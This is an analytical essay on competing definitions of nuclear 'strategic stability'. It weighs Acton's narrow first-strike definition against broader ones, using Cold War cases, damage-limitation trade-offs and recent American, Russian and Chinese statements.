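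Wilson put his larger claim most directly in a Harvard Gazette interview, *Cold War arms-control pioneers perhaps weren’t peacemakers we thought they were*. He says the scientists who promoted stability represented military institutions and successful weapons contractors, despite their reputation as independent critics of the arms industry, and always argued for more research into better weapons. They dismissed disarmament as destabilising, arguing that the first country to rearm in a disarmed world would have a great advantage. He points out that this argument was convenient for the research organisations behind them.

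Some of Wilson's evidence is in dispute. In January 2026 he wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the physicists Hans Bethe and Richard Garwin had helped to develop the missile defences they criticised in public. In *Responsibility in scholarship*, Bernstein (2026) accused him of misreading his documents. For example, presidential advisers wrote in 1960 that there "may be valid arguments" on one question about a missile defence system, but Wilson reported that there were valid arguments. Garwin had also disclosed to every US senator in 1969 that he had contributed to the concepts behind the system he was opposing. Bernstein's complaints concern two physicists and missile defence, so they do not affect most of Wilson's account of stability.

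Even if Wilson is right throughout, an argument can be true regardless of the interests of the people who made it. For example, bombers parked beside their fuel tanks were easy to destroy, no matter who paid the analyst who said so. His more useful finding is that strategists applied the idea flexibly and sometimes inconsistently, often to justify policies they preferred for other reasons.

Yost, who is on the other side of the argument about weapons, makes much the same complaint. He warns that people justify their proposals by calling them "stabilising". His example is Sergey Lavrov, the Russian foreign minister, who in 2010 listed American missile defences and an imbalance in conventional weapons among the threats to strategic stability. Yost also believes that the doctrine held back American weapons. In 1970 the Pentagon's research director, John Foster, told Congress that he had cancelled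 work that might have made missile warheads more accurate, so that the Soviets would not fear for their deterrent. Acton calls this a single minor example and says that American missile accuracy improved relentlessly. If people could use the same word to justify both cancelling weapons research and asking for more of it, that is at least as much a reason to define the term narrowly as to abandon it.

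### 1914, Pearl Harbor and a naval race

Early strategists feared, from their reading of history, that arms and war plans could start a war by themselves. Gavin argues that they misread that history.

Gavin writes that most historians now see the First World War as the result of deliberate political choices. In the account strategists knew, mobilisation plans dragged Europe into the war. An army that mobilised late risked meeting its enemy unready, so each country's preparations forced the next to prepare. In the most extreme version, no government wanted the war. Gavin agrees with the historian Marc Trachtenberg that strategists should have asked what statesmen could have done differently during the July crisis and in the years before it.

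The events of 1914 are strong evidence against the extreme version, but weaker evidence against the modest claim that military timetables shortened the time for diplomacy, because a government can choose war deliberately and still choose the day for military reasons. Gavin thinks historians have undermined the milder versions too, but it is harder to establish how much the timetables added than whether they were the main cause. The old story may have done some good. Kennedy had read Barbara Tuchman's *The Guns of August*, a popular account of the miscalculations of 1914, and was deeply impressed by it. During the Cuban crisis he told his brother that he would not push the Russians an inch further than necessary.

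Gavin argues that only the place and time of the attack on Pearl Harbor were a surprise, although it taught Americans to fear an attack without warning. The Roosevelt administration had demanded that Japan leave its alliance with Germany and Italy and give up its gains in China and Southeast Asia, and both governments understood that this made war very likely. American officials had thought an attack on the Philippines much more likely than one on Hawaii. The case is firm evidence that surprise attacks usually grow out of visible disputes. It does not illustrate Schelling's reciprocal fear, since Japan did not attack out of fear of an imminent American strike. But the fleet's exposure helps explain how the war began, because once the dispute had led Japan to decide to fight, the American ships were within reach and worth destroying first.

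Gavin's third case is the naval competition between Britain and France, the most intense arms race of the mid-nineteenth century. It did not lead to war or anything close to it, although both countries fought powers they were not racing. The case disproves the idea that arms races always end in war, but it cannot show that they never make war more likely, and Gavin acknowledges that scholars have reached no consensus on whether they do. Neither answer would undermine Acton's definition, which doesn't depend on whether a race ends in war.

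These cases are also a poor guide to nuclear weapons. The United States lost much of its Pacific battle fleet in one morning and won the war less than four years later. A country that lost its nuclear forces that quickly might have no chance to recover, so a leader who expected an attack would have a far stronger reason to strike first. History before 1945 cannot show how leaders behave under that pressure. Schelling's generation relied on this history, so their theory depends more on reasoning alone than they believed.

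### The Soviet missiles of the 1970s

The strongest case against the theory comes from the history of the nuclear age. Many American officials expected the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences to slow the Soviet build-up. They reasoned that if American cities had no shield, Moscow could be sure of its ability to retaliate and would not need more missiles. Instead, the Soviet Union greatly expanded its intercontinental missile force. By around 1980, about 70 percent of its long-range warheads were on multiple-warhead missiles in fixed silos, a strange choice for a government whose main concern was surviving a first strike. Soviet leaders had never accepted mutual vulnerability as a goal. Former officials also told the researcher John Hines and his colleagues that missile production continued largely to satisfy the defence industry.

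The Soviet build-up is undisputed, and it refutes the claim that a country stops building weapons once its forces are safe. Acton replies that over-enthusiastic analysts made this claim by mistake and that it is not part of the theory. The Soviets needed a secure force before they would stop, but having one was not enough, because states build weapons for many reasons. He proposes testing instead whether states that fear for their forces start to build. The Soviet Union fits this pattern, because its vulnerable forces had put it at a serious disadvantage over Berlin in 1961 and Cuba in 1962, and a long build-up followed.

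This test is reasonable, but to be fair it would also have to include vulnerable states that did not build more weapons, most obviously China. Gavin observes that until quite recently China seemed relatively relaxed about facing two rivals with far larger arsenals. Acton could answer that China had an incentive to build but chose not to act on it, or that its leaders did not feel the fear that outsiders thought they should. Either answer preserves the definition but makes it less useful for prediction, because an analyst who knows that a country's missiles are exposed still can't tell whether it will build more.

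Yost describes a case that supports Acton. In the late 1970s American experts feared that new Soviet missiles could destroy most American missiles in their silos. The Carter administration responded by spending more on defence and better protecting its nuclear forces, and the Reagan administration continued both policies. Using a Soviet archive, the researcher Pavel Podvig later found that American intelligence had credited Soviet missiles with an ability to destroy silos that they had barely achieved by 1991, a decade later. Fear of a first strike, much of it mistaken, therefore helped to drive the American build-up, but the Soviet build-up to which the United States was responding had little to do with such fear.

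One recent defence of the concept of strategic stability does not depend on why states build weapons. The political scientist Vipin Narang had called belief in strategic stability a "shibboleth", repeated without examination. A colleague's reply, *Can Arms Races and Strategic Instability be Good?*, defines stability as an equilibrium in which neither side sees a need for significant changes to its nuclear forces. In a fast build-up, forces change more quickly than either government can understand them, and one side may see a temporary advantage and feel it must act before the advantage disappears. On this view, the Soviet missiles were destabilising even if they were built only to keep factories busy. The argument is plausible, but it defends a broader concept than Acton's, which does not count such missiles as destabilising.

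### Four times that fear moved nuclear forces

Acton's own evidence consists mainly of occasions when a government changed the position or readiness of its nuclear forces because it feared attack. The four most notable cases differ considerably in their strength as evidence.

The most consequential example is Khrushchev's decision to put missiles in Cuba. Until 1962 he had been content with a small long-range force. Early that year he learned that the Americans had examined a plan for a first strike during the Berlin crisis in the summer of 1961, the summer Kennedy read Schelling's memo. According to Acton, this news appears to have made Moscow fear that the Americans were eager to exploit their lead, and to have contributed to the decision to send two existing types of missile to the island. This fear was probably one of several motives, since Khrushchev also wanted to protect Fidel Castro's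 government. Yost cites the historian Mark Kramer's 1990 warning that without Soviet documents nobody could check what former officials said about such decisions.

The Soviet Union may also have put its nuclear forces on alert during the crisis. Most accounts assume it did not, but Acton cites Pentagon documents from 1962 and 1963 which indicate that these forces went on alert on 24 October. He also cites a once-classified 1981 study that mentions an alert of Soviet submarines. These American observations of Soviet behaviour may show that the forces were readied, but not whether Moscow feared an attack or wanted to send a signal.

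The Chinese alert of 18 October 1969 fits the narrow definition best, because in Acton's account both the action and the motive are clear. During a border crisis with the Soviet Union, China's defence minister, Lin Biao, put the country's nuclear forces on alert because he feared that a Soviet nuclear attack was imminent. The fear had some basis. Yost notes that Soviet officials asked the American government that year how it might react to a strike on China's nuclear installations. The alert is also what Schelling's theory would predict, since China's force was small and new, and China had good reason to doubt that it would survive an attack. But the theory's worst outcome, the use of nuclear weapons, did not follow.

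In August 1978 two Soviet missile submarines came unusually close to the East Coast of the United States, where their missiles could reach American bomber bases with very little warning. The Americans raised the alert level at five bases of the Strategic Air Command, which ran the nuclear bombers, and then moved aircraft away from those bases. The reason for the move is as clear as in the Chinese case, and Acton quotes a description of the submarines as "dangerously close". But there was no political crisis, and nothing in his account suggests that Washington expected a war. The episode shows that Wohlstetter's problem of bombers on the ground remained twenty years later, but it is not evidence that the two countries came close to fighting.

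Able Archer, a NATO exercise in November 1983 that rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons, is the weakest of the four. Acton says only that the Soviet Union "may have" alerted some of its nuclear forces. Yost relies on the historian Gordon Barrass, who found that Soviet military intelligence was not alarmed when the mock launch order came, because it knew it was watching an exercise. There is better evidence for the fear behind the episode than for the alert. In 1990 a review by the president's intelligence advisers concluded that American agencies had been wrong to dismiss Soviet alarm in those years as posturing. Some Soviet leaders were afraid, but that doesn't mean they were about to strike.

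The cases of 1962, 1969 and 1978 are strong evidence that fear of a first strike can change what governments do with their nuclear forces. They can't show how often it does, because Acton chose them for the fact that fear led to action, and a government that was frightened but did nothing would leave historians much less to find.

### What the theory claimed

Acton accepts the sceptics' main premise, that the primary causes of conflict are political, economic or historical, and says that supporters of strategic stability never claimed otherwise. He quotes Jervis, who wrote that "crisis instability can interact with political conflict" and that arms controllers never expected crisis instability to cause a war without political conflict. British submarines, for example, could destroy a number of American cities, but no American government worries about them.

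Acton's version of the theory is this modest, but some of its founders claimed more. Schelling wrote in 1960 that arms were hardly the only cause of international conflict, but a year later, in a passage Gavin quotes, he and Halperin called military technology and military expectations "a main determinant of the likelihood of war". A May 1961 report from a panel under Schelling's name went further, treating surprise attack, accidental war and miscalculation as closely related problems that together "comprise the problem of general war". That leaves little room for a war that somebody wants. Leading strategists therefore did believe the idea that Gavin and Yost attack, that weapons drive events, although Acton no longer defends it.

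The smaller claim that remains is that, in an already severe crisis, exposed nuclear forces make a first strike more likely than protected ones would. Most of the evidence against the theory does not bear on this claim. The Anglo-French race never produced a severe enough crisis, Japan did not fear an imminent American attack, and the Soviet build-up of the 1970s is evidence about why states buy weapons. Only July 1914 bears on the claim directly, and the sceptics have the stronger argument there, though that case involved armies and railways rather than missiles.

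### Forty years without a nuclear war

Nobody can test the conditional claim by counting nuclear wars between rivals, because there have been none. Yost thinks this makes it impossible to assess objectively how strong deterrence between Washington and Moscow was. The absence of fighting does not prove that threats of retaliation caused the restraint or that the restraint would have lasted.

Simple arithmetic supports him. If two rivals had a constant 1 percent chance of nuclear war each year, they would have about a 67 percent chance of getting through forty years without one. If the yearly chance were 0.1 percent, they would have about a 96 percent chance. Forty years without nuclear war are likely in both cases, so they do little to show which risk the rivals face, even though one is ten times the other. The record can rule out only very high risks, such as 10 percent a year, at which the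 chance of avoiding nuclear war for forty years would be less than 2 percent.

Protecting missiles and bombers might therefore have reduced the yearly risk from 1 percent to 0.1 percent, or might have done nothing, and the outcome would probably have looked the same. This makes it hard both to credit strategic stability with keeping the peace and to infer from the peace that exposed forces were never very dangerous. The superpowers also spent heavily to correct the weakness that Wohlstetter had described, so severe crises coincided with badly exposed forces in only a few years. The crises over Berlin and Cuba fell in those years and ended without nuclear use, which is reassuring, but they are too few to support a general rule.

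One advantage of Acton's definition is that it refers to changes in force posture, which have happened often enough for historians to study. They can find out who ordered an alert and what that person had been told and feared. Historians have no such record of the step from an alert to a launch.

Even Yost gives the theory some credit on that last step. He writes that, other things being equal, secure retaliatory forces might well be more stabilising in a crisis than vulnerable missiles that each carry many warheads. But he doubts that other things are ever equal, and thinks a leader's personality or the stakes in a dispute could easily matter more.

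## Does a broader definition lose its analytic use?

If other things are never equal, as Yost suspects, a policy that removes one reason for using nuclear weapons may strengthen another. Acton bases his argument for a narrow definition on this possibility.

### Different reasons, different remedies

Acton starts with what a government can do about each danger. If a state might launch nuclear weapons because it fears a first strike, the best remedies are forces that are harder to destroy, better protected command systems, better early warning and reliable communication in a crisis. These measures would do little about a weak state that plans to use nuclear weapons because it expects to lose a conventional war. That danger might call for narrowing the gap in conventional forces, finding non-nuclear answers to chemical and biological weapons, or giving up policies such as regime change.

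The need for different remedies is a weak reason to avoid a common term, since doctors treat bacterial and viral pneumonia differently and call both pneumonia. Acton's stronger point is that a remedy for one danger can make the other worse. A government then has to choose which danger to accept more of, and if one word covers both, people on either side can call their own policy stabilising.

The American government has used "stability" loosely. Acton counted 49 uses of "stable", "stability" and "instability" in the main text of the 2010 Nuclear Posture Review, which defines none of them. Most of these uses concern incentives to strike first. But the review also recommends a treaty banning nuclear tests, partly on the grounds that it would strengthen strategic stability by making nuclear weapons less prominent in other countries' defence plans. Reducing incentives to strike first and making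 nuclear weapons less prominent may both be worthwhile, but they address different dangers, and the word "stability" doesn't distinguish between them.

### The bet behind damage limitation

Acton's main example is damage limitation, which means reducing the harm a nuclear war would do to one's own country by destroying enemy weapons before launch or in flight. Its American supporters argued during the Cold War that Moscow would be less inclined to invade Western Europe if it believed the United States could survive a nuclear war relatively unharmed. They accepted that Soviet leaders might then be a little more likely to fire first in a crisis, for fear of losing their weapons, but they expected a larger fall in the chance that the United States would have to use nuclear weapons against an invasion.

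Some invented numbers show what they were betting on. Suppose the chance of a conventional war is 10 percent. If war comes, there is a 5 percent chance that the Soviet Union fires first out of fear and a 20 percent chance that the United States fires first to avoid defeat. A damage-limiting force raises the 5 percent to 30 percent and leaves the 20 percent alone, but it also makes war less likely. The result depends on how much less likely:

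| Chance of first use | No damage limitation, war 10% likely | Damage limitation, war 4% likely | Damage limitation, war 6% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| From fear of a first strike | 0.5% | 1.2% | 1.8% |
| To avoid conventional defeat | 2.0% | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| Total | 2.5% | 2.0% | 3.0% |

With these numbers, the policy lowers the total only if it cuts the chance of war by more than half. A supporter and an opponent could agree that the top row would rise and disagree only about how well the policy would deter an invasion. If they discussed only the total, one would call damage limitation stabilising and the other would call it destabilising, without identifying the estimate they disputed. The total also counts every first use as equally bad, though a single weapon fired at an invading army would have very different results from a large strike on missile silos.

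The table also shows a weakness in relying on the narrow definition alone. The total is the figure a government should most want to reduce, but an official who looked only at the top row would reject damage limitation even where it made nuclear war less likely. Acton does not recommend this. He takes no position on whether damage limitation works. He says only that serious people believe it does and that a good definition should make their argument easy to state.

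Some strategists now make a similar argument about weaker nuclear powers. They argue that a leader who is losing a war against the United States and expects to be overthrown might fire a nuclear weapon to make Washington back down. They want the United States to be able to destroy all or nearly all of such a country's nuclear weapons, so that its leader would not dare use one. They concede that he might put his forces on a hair trigger in response, but think the benefits outweigh that risk.

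Opponents of damage limitation face a milder form of the same choice. Many of them think nuclear threats work because a crisis might get out of control, so removing that danger would also reduce restraint somewhat. Jervis, whom Acton quotes, wrote that "too much stability could make the world safe for coercion and violence", though he doubted that arms control would ever be that successful.

### The argument over China

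Glaser and Fetter (2016) examined the same bet for the United States and China. China then had about 45 missiles that could reach American cities, with the destructive power of roughly 45 to 90 one-megaton warheads. If one counts deaths from fire as well as blast, about 40 such warheads could kill a fifth of the American population, which was roughly the Pentagon's Cold War standard for devastating retaliation. To keep China below that standard, the United States would have had to eliminate about half of the Chinese force's destructive power. Glaser and Fetter thought this was well within its capability.

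They still advised against trying to keep this advantage. China was deploying mobile missiles, which are hard to find and could eventually make damage limitation impossible. They thought the benefit was small, because American and allied conventional forces should be able to stop China from winning a major war, and the risk that such a war would turn nuclear should help to deter it. They judged the harms to be larger. Both sides would have reason to act quickly in a crisis, and China might fire a few weapons early for fear of losing the rest. The competition would also strain relations, making a serious crisis more likely. If they are right about that last point, the chance of war in the table above should go up rather than down, and the bet has a worse expected outcome in every row.

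Green and Long replied in the same journal that damage limitation was far more feasible over a long arms race than Glaser and Fetter had argued, and that it could be a vital part of American strategy. Later events have supported Glaser and Fetter on feasibility. They cited a forecast of slightly more than 100 Chinese intercontinental missiles by 2030, but by late 2024 Ford was describing China as "sprinting" towards at least parity with the United States.

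Talmadge (2019) describes an American reaction that supports Acton's complaint about broad terms. China seemed to be improving its arsenal mainly so that more of it would survive an attack, but this worried American officials, probably because it would reduce America's ability to limit damage. Missiles that can survive an attack give Beijing less reason to fire early, so they increase stability in Acton's sense. An official who wanted to preserve damage limitation might still call them destabilising, meaning that they weakened American promises to allies. That use of the word would obscure his objection to missiles that made China less afraid.

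But Glaser, Fetter and their critics clearly set out the possible benefits and drawbacks of damage limitation, and none of their arguments depended on how strategic stability is defined. Acton's argument with Colby over the low-yield submarine warhead was also easy to follow, though they defined stability differently. A broad definition makes it easier to ignore a rival's fear of a first strike, but a careful writer can consider that fear under any definition.

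Acton's definition also combines dangers whose remedies conflict. Dispersing missiles protects them but raises the risk of accidents, and in Schelling's example of the growing arsenals, an arms race made a first strike harder. If conflicting remedies were enough reason to split a term, Acton, who wants to join crisis stability and arms race stability, would have to keep them apart.

His answer, that vulnerable forces cause both, is a good one. A state losing a conventional war has a different problem, which it would still have if all its missiles were safe at sea. This common cause justifies the boundary of the narrow definition better than the trade-off does.

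### Three cases

The definitions are easier to compare when applied to the same three cases. In the first, one nuclear-armed great power invades another. The defender's nuclear forces are safe, but its army is losing, and it fires one nuclear weapon to stop the invasion. In the second, a state deploys missile defences. In the third, two nuclear-armed great powers break off economic relations but leave their forces unchanged, and neither expects an attack.

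| Whose definition | One weapon fired to stop an invasion | Missile defences deployed | Economic relations broken off | Can it return a clear "unstable"? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acton | No | If a rival fears for its forces | No | Yes, if the motive is known |
| Warner, first level | Yes | If a rival has reason to build or fire | No | Yes, and too easily |
| Colby | No | If they create a reason to strike early | No | Only if nobody disputes whose interests are vital |
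| Ford | Yes | If an attack would now pay | If an attack would now pay | Yes, if the costs and gains are known |
| Warner, second level | Yes | No | No | Yes, once fighting starts |
| Walton and Gray | Yes | One influence among many | Less stable, by an unknown amount | Only in extreme cases |
| Warner, third level | Yes | If relations suffer | Yes | Yes, and too easily |

The definition from the United States Institute of Peace group would give much the same results as Ford's, but its users would also have to agree on which interests are vital.

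The definitions differ most over the case in which the invaded defender fires a single nuclear weapon. Under Acton's definition this is not instability, because the defender did not act from fear of a nuclear attack. Under Colby's it is not instability either, because the defender was protecting a vital interest. The relationship is unstable under Ford's definition, Walton and Gray's, and Warner's two broader levels, but it would be even if the defender had never fired, since the invasion is enough. Only Warner's first level classes the relationship as unstable because of the nuclear weapon. Many people would expect any definition of nuclear stability to do the same, and this is the best argument for Warner's version over Acton's.

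Under nearly every definition, judging missile defences requires more facts. Acton would need to know how many of the rival's missiles could survive a first strike and get past the interceptors, and how many the rival thinks could. Ford would need to know whether the shield makes an attack worthwhile. None of these definitions supports the common claim that missile defences are destabilising without details of a particular shield and rival. Only Warner's second level gives an immediate answer, because nobody is fighting.

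The economic break can reduce stability under Ford's definition, as well as under definitions based on political relations. In the earlier table for great powers A and B, peace was worth 0 to A and a lone attack −20. Suppose 25 of the units that A would lose by attacking were the value of its trade with B. Once that trade has ended, peace is worth −25 to A, while a lone attack is still worth −20. A now does better by attacking, although neither side has moved a missile. Under Acton's definition, stability would not change until one government began to fear a nuclear attack.

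Broad definitions are not always vague, as the last column shows. Warner's second level is very broad but the easiest to apply, because anyone can see whether two countries are fighting. However, it gives no warning. India and Pakistan would have passed its test the day before they began fighting in May 2025.

Warner's first level has the opposite fault, because almost any nuclear relationship can count as unstable under it. In 2010 both Washington and Moscow reserved the right to use nuclear weapons first in extreme circumstances. If an incentive that would arise only in some future war counts, their relationship was unstable then and in nearly every other year. Acton's definition has nearly the same problem. He writes that every nuclear-armed state has mobile missiles, missile submarines or both, and presumes that states pursued most of these programmes partly because they feared for the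 survival of their forces.

### What gets counted

A precise definition may also lead analysts to study whatever is easiest to measure. Gallagher, in *Re-thinking the Unthinkable*, argues that this happened in arms control. Physicists, engineers and economists dominated the field in the United States and trusted technical analysis more than political judgement. They accepted that political and psychological influences affect the chance of war but treated them as beyond a strategist's control. As a result, she thinks, they became good at recommending changes to weapons but poor at understanding why governments accept or block agreements.

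For example, Robert Ewers, an American air force officer, wrote about stability for CUWS (2016), a research centre at the US Air University. He set aside war in general and relations between states, because he considered nuclear weapons the last part of stability to fail. He then identified three elements of strategic stability: the number of weapons, the choice of targets and the defences. His list omits what leaders believe about each other and how they communicate in a crisis. He also found that two equal sides are more stable with more weapons than with fewer.

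Acton's definition does not require this, since it covers imagined threats and human error as well as hardware. Gallagher's criticism applies better to the Kent–Thaler index. A narrow aim also does not require purely technical means. Gallagher recounts that in the early 1950s a State Department advisory committee under the physicist Robert Oppenheimer proposed limiting nuclear forces so that neither side feared a "sudden knock-out blow". It also wanted steady diplomacy to learn what Soviet leaders thought, and an effort to persuade Americans that nuclear superiority would not protect them for long.

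Gallagher's second argument is harder to answer. Schelling and Halperin wanted both superpowers to have secure forces. Reagan administration officials believed Soviet leaders were aggressive and preparing to fight and win a nuclear war, so they wanted superior American forces. Both groups said they were pursuing stability. Under Acton's definition, the Reagan officials would have had to say whether superior forces might frighten Moscow into firing first. But most of the disagreement was about what Soviet leaders intended, which the definition could not have settled.

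### The promise in the name

A policy can pass Acton's test and still make war more likely. Suppose the United States announced that it would never use nuclear weapons to defend Europe and dismantled the forces meant for that purpose. Russia would have less reason to fear an American first strike, but it might also be less deterred from invading Estonia. Ford thinks something like this is already happening. He grants that relations with Russia may be stable in the first-strike sense, but says they do not feel stable "in any common-sense usage of the term". He suggests that stability between the two large arsenals has contributed to instability below that level.

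Acton would accept most of this. He says that strategic stability is only one standard for judging nuclear policy, alongside the effectiveness of deterrence, cost, bureaucratic feasibility, domestic politics and relations with allies. The Estonian example would do badly on deterrence and relations with allies. His reply is consistent, but it means that officials learn much less from a favourable verdict on strategic stability than the phrase suggests. Someone told that a policy is "strategically stable" will reasonably assume that it makes war less likely.

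Acton concedes that the name "strategic stability" is a problem. He calls it grandiose, says it sounds like a concept meant to predict whether states will get along, and suggests that "deterrence stability" might have been better. Gallagher uses that term for what Schelling and Halperin were trying to increase, and it is close to the phrase Schelling's generation used.

Renaming the concept "deterrence stability" would remove the suggestion that it covers all of strategy, but it could create a different confusion, because Acton wants to keep stability separate from the effectiveness of deterrence. Supporters of damage limitation could say that their policy makes deterrence stronger and therefore more stable, which is close to what Colby already believes. A plainer name, such as "freedom from fear of a first strike", would be clumsier but much harder to misread, though it would not quite fit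 Acton's wording, which covers fear of any nuclear first use in a crisis.

### What later writers have done with it

People still use the term in many senses despite Acton's chapter. Ten years later, Kühn (2023), in *Strategic Stability in the 21st Century*, called the concept "conceptually fuzzy". Some writers have cited Acton for a definition he was arguing against. Zatsepina (2026), in *Waltzing into uncertainty*, credits him with defining strategic stability as the absence of incentives for nuclear first use and for arms racing. That is Warner's first level, without Acton's limit to a single motive. McDowell takes the same wording from a later article by Acton and correctly attributes it to Warner, but calls it one of the narrowest definitions available.

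The slip does little harm to Zatsepina's argument, because her article is mainly about governments that misread each other's intentions, a danger both definitions cover. But it suggests that the distinction is hard to maintain. The two definitions differ by one clause about motive, and a writer who needs a one-line definition is likely to drop that clause.

The Russian arms control specialist Arbatov (2023), in *Updating the Concept of Strategic Stability*, a memo from about 2018, would amend the 1990 American–Soviet statement in the direction Acton resists. He wants it to cover incentives for "a first use of nuclear weapons" as well as for a first strike, because he thinks any nuclear use, however limited, is likely to escalate. This is a serious reason to care about the losing state's single weapon, because if using it might lead to a general nuclear war, the state's motive matters less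 than the consequences.

Arbatov's proposals nonetheless support Acton's point about remedies. He would cut back weapons that threaten the other side's nuclear forces and command systems, agree on limits to missile defences, restrict anti-satellite weapons and cyberattacks on command systems, and save the existing treaties. Nearly all of these measures address the fear of a first strike. He has added limited nuclear use to the definition, but his main remedy for it is a shared understanding that it should be ruled out. He does not propose to reduce the conventional imbalance that might tempt a government losing a war to break that understanding.

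Payne and Dodge, writing for the think tank NIPP (2021), argue that the Cold War habit of sorting forces into stabilising and destabilising ones now offers little useful guidance, particularly given Russia's apparent views on first use. Troitskiy (2021), by contrast, complains that people have used calls for a new definition to justify dropping a clear one that both superpowers had accepted. His complaint applies to narrowing the term as well as broadening it, since either change gives a government an excuse to say the old commitments no longer apply.

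### Separate words for separate dangers

One compromise is to use a separate term for each danger: first use from fear of a nuclear attack, first use to avoid conventional defeat, war between great powers, and hostile political relations. Acton and Ford both come close to proposing this. In Colby and Gerson's volume, Ford separates nuclear stability from strategic stability because combining them "would tend to obscure important points". Acton makes the same argument for his own distinction. They agree that one term should not cover both fear of a first strike and great-power war, but disagree about which should keep the name "strategic stability".

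Separate names for the different meanings of strategic stability would end some disputes. Colby and Acton, for example, would not have needed to discuss what stability means. They would still have disagreed about how Russian officials would see the low-yield warhead, because that question does not depend on the definition.

New names also would not help a government decide how much of one danger to accept to reduce another. In the damage limitation example, two officials might agree on every number in the table and still choose differently, because one thought a nuclear war begun in panic would probably be larger than one begun to stop an invasion. Gallagher's account of the 1980s suggests that such choices depend heavily on what people already believe about the adversary.

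People also have a reason to keep competing for the old phrase. Hardly anyone is against stability, so a weapon labelled "destabilising" is harder to defend in a budget hearing than one described as increasing a rival's fear of a first strike while improving deterrence in Europe. The longer description is more accurate, and it leads people to ask how large each effect is.

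## Must rivals share a definition?

On 19 November 2026 the presidents of China, Russia and the United States met in Shenzhen and committed themselves to "maintaining strategic stability and international security". Their declaration, printed in Xinhua's *Full text* (2026), does not define strategic stability. Its numbered points cover United Nations reform, supplies of refined petroleum, the International Criminal Court and a future dialogue on nuclear risks. The three governments have used the term in different senses for years, and leaving it undefined let each of them sign.

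### Washington: mostly the first strike

When American officials talk about stability, they usually have the first strike in mind, but not always. The 2010 Nuclear Posture Review, which uses "stability" and related words 49 times without defining them, promised talks with Russia and China to promote "more stable, resilient, and transparent strategic relationships", a line Gerson quotes in Colby and Gerson's volume. A stable relationship could mean that neither side fears for its missiles, or only that the two governments get along. The 2022 review warned that the United States would soon face two major nuclear rivals at once and that this would put new stress on stability, again without defining the term.

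The 2010 review tied a nuclear test ban to strategic stability on rather loose grounds. A proposal in May 2026 also linked testing to strategic stability, when the United States, Britain and France called for multilateral "strategic stability talks" on how to detect nuclear tests, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026). Better monitoring might slow the development of new warheads, but it would do little to protect missiles from a first strike.

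A more serious inconsistency concerns missile defence. Schelling credits McNamara with persuading the Soviets that missile defences complement a pre-emptive attack. In January 2025 President Trump ordered a shield, later named Golden Dome, to cover attacks from "peer" adversaries as well as small ones. One aim in the order is to guarantee America's own second-strike capability. This is only half of Schelling's idea, because it doesn't address whether Russia and China could still count on being able to retaliate.

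### Moscow: missile shields, conventional armies and protests

McDowell finds that Russian official documents use "strategic stability" both narrowly and broadly. The military doctrine of February 2010 lists missile defences, long-range conventional precision weapons and interference with command and early-warning systems among the dangers and threats to Russia. All of these could leave Russia unable to retaliate, so they also fit Acton's definition. Like Acton, McDowell includes fears of missile defences that do not yet work.

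Other Russian concerns do not fit the narrow definition. At the United Nations in 2011, Lavrov again complained about imbalances in conventional arms and said progress on them was inseparable from nuclear reductions, though a larger army does not by itself endanger missiles in their silos. The 2010 doctrine also lists attempts "to destabilize the situation in individual states and regions and to undermine strategic stability". McDowell thinks the drafters probably meant the "colour revolutions", the protests that brought down governments in Georgia, Ukraine and Kyrgyzstan between 2003 and 2005. On that reading, a change of government in Kyiv counts as strategic instability even if it does not affect nuclear forces.

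He may be reading too much into it. The sentence joins two dangers with "and", and people who draft official lists often put different kinds of things on one line. His other evidence is better. In 2010 the armed forces had the task of maintaining "strategic stability and the nuclear deterrence potential". In the 2014 doctrine the same task became "global and regional stability and the nuclear deterrence potential", which suggests the drafters thought the two phrases meant much the same. Russia's 2016 foreign policy concept is plainer, accepting further nuclear cuts only if negotiators take account of every factor affecting global strategic stability, "without exception".

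Russian scholars disagree among themselves about how to define strategic stability. Arbatov would keep the 1990 American–Soviet formula and extend it to cover limited nuclear use. In 2019 Sergei Karaganov and Dmitry Suslov, of the Higher School of Economics in Moscow, proposed a much broader definition, under which relations are stable when nuclear powers can prevent any armed clash with each other, deliberate or accidental, since any clash might grow into nuclear war. That is close to Warner's second level. They also thought that traditional arms control was largely over and that contacts between military staffs would do more good, while Arbatov still wanted treaties with verified limits. Dmitri Trenin, then director of the Carnegie Moscow Center, stood somewhere between them. He expected fewer treaties and put his hopes in reliable communication and restraint.

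Defining strategic stability to cover every armed clash does not commit an author to caution. In 2023 Karaganov argued that Russia might have to use nuclear weapons against a European country to make the West afraid again. Arbatov and two colleagues published a rebuttal warning that such a strike would be likely to escalate. They disagreed about what would happen after Russia used a nuclear weapon, and no definition could have settled that.

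### What Russia and China say together

The fullest recent official text is China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *JOINT STATEMENT by the People’s Republic of China and the Russian Federation* (2025), which the two governments issued in Moscow on 8 May 2025. The subject is "global strategic stability", and again there is no definition. Most of the text consists of complaints about the United States and its allies. They can be sorted by asking whether each would give a government reason to fear for its nuclear forces:

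| Complaint | Reason to fear for nuclear forces? |
|---|---|
| Golden Dome | Yes, it might stop the missiles that survive a first strike |
| Conventional weapons able to destroy missiles before launch | Yes |
| Medium-range missiles based near Russia or China | Yes, because they leave little warning |
| Interceptors and other weapons in orbit | Yes, if they can stop missiles or blind satellites |
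| Alliances that expand towards Russian or Chinese borders | Only if they bring such weapons closer |
| American nuclear protection of allies | In part, where it involves weapons based nearby |
| AUKUS, the American, British and Australian defence partnership | Only if its bases help to threaten Chinese forces |
| American military biological research | No |
| Export controls meant to hold back other countries | No |

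The central accusation fits the narrow definition of strategic stability. Moscow and Beijing describe a strategy of striking first with precise conventional weapons, perhaps together with nuclear ones, and then using defences to stop "a radically weakened retaliatory strike". This is McNamara's argument, now used against Washington. Liang (2025), in *China, Russia Sharpen ‘Golden Dome’ Missile Defense Critique*, reads this as an allegation that the United States is deliberately acquiring a first-strike capability. An American official who shared Acton's definition could deny the allegation but would have to agree that it concerns strategic stability.

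Colby treats a believable promise to defend allies as part of stability, while Russia and China list "extended nuclear deterrence" as a provocation. They therefore disagree about whether the same policy supports stability, not only about how broadly to define the term. Russia's position is also selective, because Russia announced in 2023 that it was placing nuclear weapons in Belarus.

### China and unequal arsenals

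By signing these complaints, China showed that it is willing to criticize American weapons in terms of strategic stability. It is less clear whether China thinks the concept describes its own relationship with the United States. The theory developed around two rivals whose arsenals were becoming comparable. In his foreword to Colby and Gerson's volume, Schelling pointed out that many of today's nuclear relationships are asymmetric, and he was unsure how many kinds of stability there might be among them.

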